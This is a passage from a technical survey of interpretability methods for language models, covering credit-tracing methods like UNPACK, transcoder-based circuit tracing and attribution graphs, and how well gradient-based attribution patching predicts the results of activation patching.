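ACC++ explains attention decisions but does not give each input token a score. UNPACK, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, carries credit from the logit back to the tokens using only a forward pass. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit. For an attention head, it divides this credit among the source positions according to what their values contributed. It then divides each position's share into equal thirds:

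- the key third goes to components at the source, in proportion to what they added to the score;
- the query third goes to components at the destination, also in proportion to what they added to the score;
- the value third goes to components at the source that supplied the information.

For an MLP, it divides credit among the neurons and then among the components that activated them. The process repeats until the credit reaches the embeddings.

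On 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, the indirect object received the most credit in 97% of cases, but this was the best of six configurations:

| Paths through attention | How credit is divided | Indirect object ranked first | Same, ignoring the start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | By activation | 2% | 38% |
| Keys only | By size of input to the MLP | 1% | 55% |
| Keys only | By match with the output | 21% | 58% |
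| Keys, queries and values | By activation | 64% | 99% |
| Keys, queries and values | By size of input to the MLP | 51% | 98% |
| Keys, queries and values | By match with the output | 97% | 98% |

Tracing all three paths makes the largest difference. The rest of the difference comes mainly from the start token, which often receives a lot of attention without supplying much information, so dividing credit by attention weight alone gives it too much credit. Its value had an average similarity of only 0.08 to what the name movers wrote, compared with 0.93 for the indirect object.

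Ranking "Mary" first is also a fairly easy test, because the name movers copy the answer from that position. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two mentions of "John". The first received 22.2% of the credit for the "John" logit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second position received 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. This fits the known circuit, in which repetition at the second "John" triggers suppression of that name.

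Two more design choices affect these results. The first is a floor on the number that UNPACK divides by. Suppose two components add 5 and −4 to a score of 1. Dividing each by the score turns one unit of credit into 5 and −4, and after several layers such numbers can become enormous. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values, so here it divides by 7.2 instead of 1. The shares become 0.69 and −0.56, which total 0.14, so most of the credit is lost. The floor applies whenever contributions with the opposite sign to the total make up more than a tenth of the absolute sum, which is probably often.

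In a test on ten prompts, removing the floor restored the full credit, but the indirect object then outranked the second "John" in only half of the prompts. With any floor of 0.1 or higher, it did so in all ten. The exact value seems to matter little for rankings, but some floor is essential, and with a floor the scores no longer add up to the full logit.

The second choice is how to divide a head's credit among positions after the first step. According to the paper's main text, UNPACK then uses attention weight alone, because the credit no longer refers directly to the target logit. Attention weights are never negative, so this rule can't show that a position's information worked against the result. The paper's appendix describes a different rule, which keeps using the values' contributions at every depth.

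UNPACK can also start from an internal head instead of the logit. Chen and colleagues used this to look for three connections in Wang and colleagues' circuit:

| Connection | Path | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
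| Previous token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The second and third rows are two sources of one connection, and "found" means among the 100 highest-ranked components. The team restricted each ranking to the path where the connection was already known to be. They acknowledge that overall rankings favour components with many paths, so someone studying an unknown circuit would have a harder time.

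Another problem is that UNPACK handles softmax by dividing a position's credit according to that position's own score, without comparing it with the scores of other positions. In the example with two-number queries, the S-inhibition head would get none of the credit passed back through "Mary", because it added nothing to the score for "Mary". UNPACK does find the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2, perhaps because they also raise the correct name's score, as ACC++'s trace of the sentence about Jack and Kelly suggests.

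### Pairs of learned features

A pair of components can have an exact contribution to the score that is still hard to interpret, since one MLP may write many things at once. Kamath and colleagues split the stream into learned features, which are directions found by a separately trained network, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. The score becomes a sum over pairs of query features and key features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same formula and splits each feature pair's term into how strongly the weights connect the two features, which is fixed, and how active the features are on the prompt.

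For the second "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads favor names in general and, separately, names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict other typical aunt names.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, much of the attribution goes to features on "banana", which don't explain the difference. The difference lies in which heads carry the information. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No". Freezing the attention weights would have hidden the comparison that the answer depends on.

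Kamath and colleagues' split still applies to scores, not attention weights. An analyst can inspect the terms at other positions, including negative terms, but has to find the important competitors by hand. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses the same kind of split to explain attention in a model trained further to make its attention sparse, which leaves fewer heads to inspect.

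In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid training a separate network but need paired data. They choose a feature, compare keys that match the query on it with keys that don't, and find the directions that account for the difference. In a small model with two known features, swapping both between positions moved all the attention to the new position. When the head had too few dimensions for both features, it mixed them, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly. Splitting a real attention score this way also shows how much of it the chosen features leave unexplained.

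### Where would the head have looked?

All these splits show which terms made up a score. With the scores for every position, they also show how one head's attention would change if a term were removed from its input, but not where the head would have attended if the component that produced that term had written nothing.

As with direct logit attribution, removing the component would also change the normalisation divisor, and the components between it and the head might compensate. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their method as showing what the model computed, not what it would compute if it were changed.

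Kamath and colleagues found signs of such compensation in the Aunt Sally prompt. To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to change the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and they suspect that later heads began attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

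## What changes when the parts are learned features?

The architecture defines heads and neurons, and they often serve more than one function. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. An analyst learns little from even a correct attribution to such a neuron.

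A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers different parts. It is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activation = x_1·d_1 + x_2·d_2 + … + x_D·d_D + error

Each d is the direction of one learned feature, and x is how active that feature is. There are many more features than dimensions in the vector, but almost every x is zero on a given token. The error term, which *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also calls the error node, is the part of the vector that the features fail to reconstruct. According to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a language model can simulate the activity of SAE features much more accurately than that of neurons, even when only the most active neurons are counted.

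An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP turns one vector into the next, so an analyst would still have to go through the MLP's neurons to trace credit through it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that transcoders avoid this because they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder can then replace the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation. The switch brings a new risk, because a transcoder can produce the right output in a different way from the MLP.

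### A replacement model for one prompt

The best-known method built on transcoders is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a feature s with encoder vector e_s, and the stream x at its layer,

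a_s = JumpReLU(e_s · x)

JumpReLU returns its input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Here the input is e_s · x, the pre-activation of feature s. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of a_s · d_s,ℓ over all features in layers up to ℓ, where d_s,ℓ is what s writes to that layer. Training minimises the squared error of these estimates plus a penalty on active features.

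The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
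2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, as a constant.

After the fourth step, the replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. The only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds.

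### The edges of the graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the logits are connected in the replacement model. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t)

The sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. J_ℓ e_t is t's encoder vector propagated backward to the point where s's output for layer ℓ joins the stream. The backward pass treats MLP outputs, attention weights and divisors as constants, so it follows only direct routes, through the residual stream and the value paths of attention heads, and leaves out any influence that passes through another feature.

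A small example has a residual stream of two numbers at one position, with no attention or normalisation. The token's embedding is (2, 1). Feature A, in the first layer, has encoder (1, 0), so its activation is 2, which is above its threshold of 1. It adds 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2) to the stream. The real MLP output is (0.5, 2.5), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5). Feature B, in the second layer, has encoder (1, 2).

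| Source | What it adds to the stream | Edge to B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Feature A | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Error | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Total | (2.5, 3.5) | 9.5 |

B's pre-activation is (2.5, 3.5) · (1, 2) = 9.5, exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The same is true of every feature in a real graph, because everything between two features is linear once the frozen quantities are treated as constants.

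The edges are exact only for the replacement model on this prompt. If the first number of the embedding were 0 instead of 2, A would switch off in the replacement model, the error would stay at (0.5, 0.5), and B's pre-activation would fall to 3.5. But the real MLP may have written (0.5, 2.5) because of the second number, which has not changed. In that case, the MLP's output would stay the same and B's pre-activation would be 7.5. The edges add up to 9.5 on the original prompt in either case, so they can't show which description of the MLP is right.

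### More than one pass

Each target needs its own backward pass, so the number of passes needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features. A 20-token prompt with 88 active features per token has about 1,760 active features in total. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by starting from the logits and computing incoming edges only for the most influential features.

Training the transcoder takes far more compute, although the same transcoder can then be used for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a chip used for training AI, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Training one for Llama 3.2 1B with the open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours.

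The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important part, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If M is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the logits typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. This influence is computed from absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a feature supported or opposed the answer.

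Someone still has to interpret the remaining features. Ameisen and colleagues label them by hand and group similar ones into "supernodes", which makes the graph easier to read but doesn't make its edges more accurate. Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the feature descriptions and asked it to form the groups. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate both the grouping and the descriptions, using the gradients into and out of each feature.

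### How much do the errors hide?

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect of these errors with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. (This differs from completeness as a property of contributions, which the edges fully satisfy once errors count as sources.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. If every node in a three-step chain gets 20% of its input from errors, the completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 51%.

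The graph for "Examiner interviews are available via" had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer features, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Cross-layer features help because they shorten paths. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another, while the cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in the first layer. *CLT-Forge* reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, around 0.95 and 0.8, but these come from different models and prompts.

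On unusual text, error nodes can outnumber features. When Ameisen and colleagues traced why a model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed that refusal features were active but not what had activated them. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which matters when a behavior depends on a feature staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people suppress. Ameisen and colleagues found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", so the analysis needed a second input.

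### Testing a graph by changing features

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls an attribution graph a hypothesis that becomes a finding only after an intervention. Its example is a question to Claude 3.5 Haiku about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had reached "Austin" without using the "Texas" feature, the swap might have changed nothing. Like activation patching, the swap is an intervention, because the original model recomputes its later layers after the change.

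Ameisen and colleagues did similar tests for the sum 36 + 59. The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Setting the features for a final 6 to the negative of their usual values made the model answer 98 instead of 95. This would fit the graph if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and kept the size information. By the same reasoning, negating the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

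They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace all MLPs, without error terms, and compare the most likely next token | Same token on 50% of prompts |
| Remove a feature and compare the effect on later features with the graph's influence values | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Make the same change in the original and local replacement models and compare the next layer | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

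The first result comes from prompts chosen to be difficult, which the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On its own prompts, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its transcoders. Agreement figures therefore mean little unless we know how predictable the text was.

In the third test, the differences grew over later layers, and the errors were worse in the size of the effects than in their direction. The replacement model is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of a change in the layers just after it, but a poor one many layers later.

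The case studies are also a weaker test than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge is "nearly forced" to pass, because changing a feature changes what the next feature reads by a known linear amount. The real test is whether later features and the output also respond as expected. The team usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They kept the attention weights frozen, so they couldn't detect effects that work by redirecting attention. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they used negative multiples of the original values, though features are never negative in normal operation.

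### A negative result on GPT-2 small

In a LessWrong post, David Udell describes an attempt to explain individual forward passes of GPT-2 small with ordinary SAEs. His team replicated an earlier method that scores each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss, and scores connections between features in a similar way. They tested it on five prompts and looked first at the highest-scoring feature for each.

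Only two of the five features promoted what the model predicted: a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C", and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael, which is relevant but doesn't explain why the model predicted "Jordan" in particular.

The connections were even less informative. For both successful prompts, the strongest upstream features included one that seemed to respond to casual exclamations and others with no clear meaning. Two of these features appeared for both prompts, although the prompts have little in common. Removing a feature with a clear meaning did have sensible effects on the output, but the team couldn't explain why the model wrote the features.

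Udell concludes that explanations of this kind need cross-layer features. The experiment doesn't establish that, because his team used only five prompts and didn't train a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. Anthropic's graphs also differ from his in the model, the attribution rule and the amount of manual analysis. But the experiment does show that readable features and correctly computed gradients are not enough to produce a readable explanation.

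### The right output by a different route

Olah gives a simple case where a transcoder learns a mechanism that the model doesn't have. The model computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds the same neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this point and produced the whole answer for it. The penalty on active features favours this because it is smaller for one active feature than for three.

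Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorised point.

The training penalty also favours shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders. In circuit tracing, this penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, that length only doubles, so writing to three more layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small Boolean network whose mechanism was known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. A graph from such a transcoder would leave out the intermediate step. In real language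 models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but nobody knows which is correct.

The size of the transcoder affects the explanation too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specialised features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that, in a 67-million-parameter model, increasing the number of available features from about 4,000 to 32,000 raised the number in use almost in proportion. Credit that goes to one feature in a small transcoder may therefore go to several in a large one, even though the model being explained is the same.

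### Do the features add anything to neurons?

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of single MLP neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions as those neurons. For all but one of the transcoders, these "neuron features" made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

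The other features looked less reliable. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the rest reached only about 0.05. This matters for attribution graphs because how each feature reads and writes determines both the Jacobian and the graph's edges. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the million features in one dictionary, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and about half of those were neuron features.

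A low Jacobian match is not conclusive by itself. Olah expects the real Jacobian to contain superposition noise that a good transcoder should ignore. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only derivatives, not the effects of larger changes, and their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary.

If so many useful features are neurons, an analyst might skip the transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with relevance patching, which freezes attention and splits credit equally at gates. On verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly when the other neurons were set to their averages. This was as good as circuits of SAE features, and scoring the neurons took one backward pass and no extra training. When the team scored both neurons and SAE features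 without counterfactual prompts, using zero as the baseline, neurons also gave much smaller circuits.

They then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They picked out 23 of 257 high-scoring neurons, in six groups that included "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups, all except "state", changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name capitals of other states.

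This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoders on all their measures. But that study selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had run the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of the transcoder, so the earlier comparison may have undervalued neurons.

Transcoders still do better than neurons on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature that best detected each phrase and checked the text on which it was most active. Transcoder features responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and neurons almost never did. But the researchers are unsure how far, if at all, the original model represents such features.

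## When does a gradient predict the result of a patch?

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching. It still needs a counterfactual input, but comparing the two methods tests how well the gradient predicts the intervention. Both use the same replacement activation, so any difference between their results comes from using a gradient in place of an intervention.

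The analyst runs the model on both prompts, stores the activations, and then runs a backward pass on the original prompt. For a component with activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the other,

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

where g is the gradient of the chosen output number with respect to the component. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component, while exact patching needs another run for each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs. They credit attribution patching to Neel Nanda, although researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

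If the replacement is zero, the estimate is −a · g, the negative of activation times gradient. Using this single-pass score to predict an ablation is therefore subject to the same errors as attribution patching.

### The missing terms

Write M(a) for the output number as a function of one component's activation, with everything downstream recomputed, and δ for the change a′ − a. Taylor's theorem gives

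M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Its estimate is exact if the output changes linearly along the whole path from a to a′. Otherwise, for patches small enough that the remainder is negligible, doubling the size of the patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the error.

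Suppose M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 6 and the change is −3, so the first-order estimate is −18. The true effect is 0 − 9 = −9. The estimate is twice the true effect because it uses the slope at 3, while the average slope between 3 and 0 is 3. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−3)² = 9. Adding it to the estimate gives −9, which is exact because a² has no higher-order terms.

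Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn this into a reliability score, which divides the second-order term by the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |g · δ|)

For a², the score is 18 / 36 = 0.5, so the missing term is half as large as the estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means the curvature could cancel the estimate or reverse its sign. Computing the score doesn't require running the patch.

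The score assumes that the output changes smoothly. In the earlier network with two ReLU neurons, changing x2 from 1 to 0 has an estimated effect of −2 and a true effect of 0. The second derivative at x2 = 1 is zero, so R is also zero despite this error. The activation functions and softmax in most language models are smooth, but transcoder features with sharp thresholds are not.

### How well do estimates and patches agree?

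In an early test, the gradient estimates matched exact patches poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two for connections between components in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. A straight line accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52). Its slope was 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. For the connections with the largest errors, the output changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off, as in the a² example.

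Despite this, ranking connections by attribution patching recovered the published circuit better than a much slower search with real patches on two of three standard tasks. A ranking can stay accurate even when the estimated effect sizes are far off, especially if most connections have almost no effect.

The error also depends on the kind of component. Zhang and Wang measured these median errors, relative to the true effect, in Pythia-410M, mostly after replacing one token of a factual prompt with a random one:

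| Component | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% |
| Neurons, just after the activation function | 4.3% |
| Neurons, just before the activation function | 35.2% |
| Whole residual stream at one position | 45.4% |

The two rows for neurons involve the same intervention, because patching a neuron's input also sets its output. Only the estimate differs, so attribution patching on neurons should use the gradient taken after the activation function. The effect of patching the whole residual stream is harder to estimate because the patch changes everything at that position at once.

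How well a gradient predicts the result of a patch also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patches in two robot-control models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the output of the attention block in selected layers. The correlation between estimates and patches was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49).

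Some of the errors for π0.5 were large and had the wrong sign. When the instruction reversed a direction, attribution patching gave effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 in four of the layers, while real patches gave effects from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but barely changed the ordinary correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up over the nonlinear layers after the patch. But GR00T N1.7 also has many such layers, and the two models differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause of the failure. A good result on one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even with the same procedure and robot tasks.

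### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patch, not from the nonlinear function next to the patched component. They compared the second derivative of the model's output with that of the neuron's own activation function. In three models, the output's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature left errors of more than 750%.

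This conclusion is safe for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so all the curvature must come later. It is less convincing for neurons, where the activation function seems to cause most of the error. By the chain rule, the activation function's curvature affects the model's output in proportion to the gradient at the neuron's output, but the local correction that Zhang and Wang tested omits this gradient. Moving the same patch from before the activation function to after it also cut the median error from 35.2% to 4.3%.

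One more backward pass can measure the curvature, whatever its source. The analyst keeps the first backward pass differentiable, computes the scalar g · δ, and runs a backward pass from it. The result is the vector Hδ, and half its dot product with δ is the missing second-order term. This avoids building the full Hessian H, which would be far too large. In Pythia-410M, correcting all components took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone.

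A single extra pass for all components doesn't give quite the same result as a separate pass for each, because it also includes terms for pairs of components changing together. Those terms aren't part of the effect of patching one component.

The next table shows the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The version in the last column divides the patch into five equal steps and remeasures the slope and curvature at the start of each.

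| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object identification | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object identification | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

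The correction especially improved the estimate for one head in GPT-2 small's circuit. Real patching gave the head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit made of the top 26 heads would have left it out. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly marked the first estimate as untrustworthy.

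In Pythia-410M, a single second-order correction more than doubled the error. Such a correction can overshoot when the patch is large and the curvature changes between the original and patched values. If M(a) = a⁵ and a changes from 3 to 0, the true effect is −243, the first-order estimate is −1,215 and the corrected estimate is +1,215, which is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign. Splitting the patch into shorter steps reduces this problem, because the theoretical error bound falls with the square of the number of steps.

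But the factual-recall errors stayed above 40% even with five steps. In theory, averaging the gradient along the path of a single patch also converges to the exact effect, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Too few steps therefore can't fully explain the remaining error.

Running the correction separately for each head also takes more compute than patching the head directly. Zhang and Wang count five steps as ten backward passes per head, while a patch takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Averaging gradients along each head's own path has the same problem. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head takes 1,026 forward passes. The correction is therefore most useful when all components share one extra pass.

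The reliability score can help decide which components to actually patch. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off. Zhang and Wang also propose using the score to choose which components to correct, but the score already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has the score can apply the correction without further computation.

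### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses altogether. They found two common causes of these misses, and their method, AtP*, has a separate fix for each.

The first cause is saturated attention. Suppose an attention head reads two positions, and the score for the first is 6 higher than the score for the second. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998. If a patched key lowers the first score by 12, the weight falls to 0.002. But softmax is almost flat at the original scores, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall to 0.21, which is still far too small, although the reliability score of about 6 clearly indicates that the gradient's prediction is unreliable.

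AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly, using the patched query or key, and multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, it uses the true fall of 0.995. It relies on a linear estimate only for the part of the network after the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. If a component's direct effect on the output is +5 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4, the total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, it gives −5, and the component appears to have no total effect.

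To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops the two parts from cancelling. In a 24-layer model, this takes 24 more backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

In Pythia-12B, the attention repair recovered most of the query and key components that plain attribution patching had missed. Blocking gradients recovered some important neurons, including three that plain attribution patching had ranked much too low. Two of the three had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its low rank.

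Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts also reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend the attention repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Their tests measured how quickly each method found the components with the largest effects, not how accurately it estimated the sizes of those effects.

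### Changing the softmax gradient

Softmax causes another problem because its weights always sum to one. If the score for one position falls, attention moves to other positions, and if those contain similar information, the head's output hardly changes. The gradient for an influential score can then be close to zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to counteract it. GIM computes the softmax gradient at a different temperature, a setting that controls how evenly softmax spreads its weights. It also freezes the normalisation divisors and rescales the gradients. GIM makes these changes within the usual backward pass, so it adds almost no computation.

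In this case, though, the small gradient may accurately predict the effect of a single patch. If attention moves to an equally good position, patching one score has little effect. GIM is meant to find components that matter in combination with others, not to predict the effect of one patch.

This probably explains why GIM had mixed results when Zhang and Wang tested it against single patches. In a comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with the second-order correction. But for the components with the largest effects, GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching.

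### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path, which can run between two prompts instead of starting from zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, do this for connections and call the method EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They blend the two prompts' token embeddings in five proportions, run the model on each blend, and use the average gradient in place of the single gradient in the attribution patching formula. The gradients take five times as much computation, but the amount doesn't depend on the number of connections.

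For M(a) = a², the average slope between 3 and 0 is 3, and multiplying it by the change in a, −3, gives the correct effect of −9. In a real model, the average is less exact because the blended inputs change every activation at once, while a patch changes one activation and leaves everything upstream and alongside it as it was in the original run.

The results on six tasks in GPT-2 small reflect this. The correlation with exact patches was always above 0.8 and higher than for ordinary attribution patching. But the errors were not consistently smaller, and the ranking of all 32,491 connections was less accurate. The improvement was mainly in the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for finding a circuit.

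One of those connections runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP. On verb agreement, attribution patching scored it too low, and the resulting circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoided this failure. But on indirect object identification, circuits from both methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact patches quickly reached more than 80%.

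Hanna and colleagues also tested a version of EAP-IG that averages only two gradients, one from each of the original prompts. It did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement, and it needs just one more backward pass than attribution patching.

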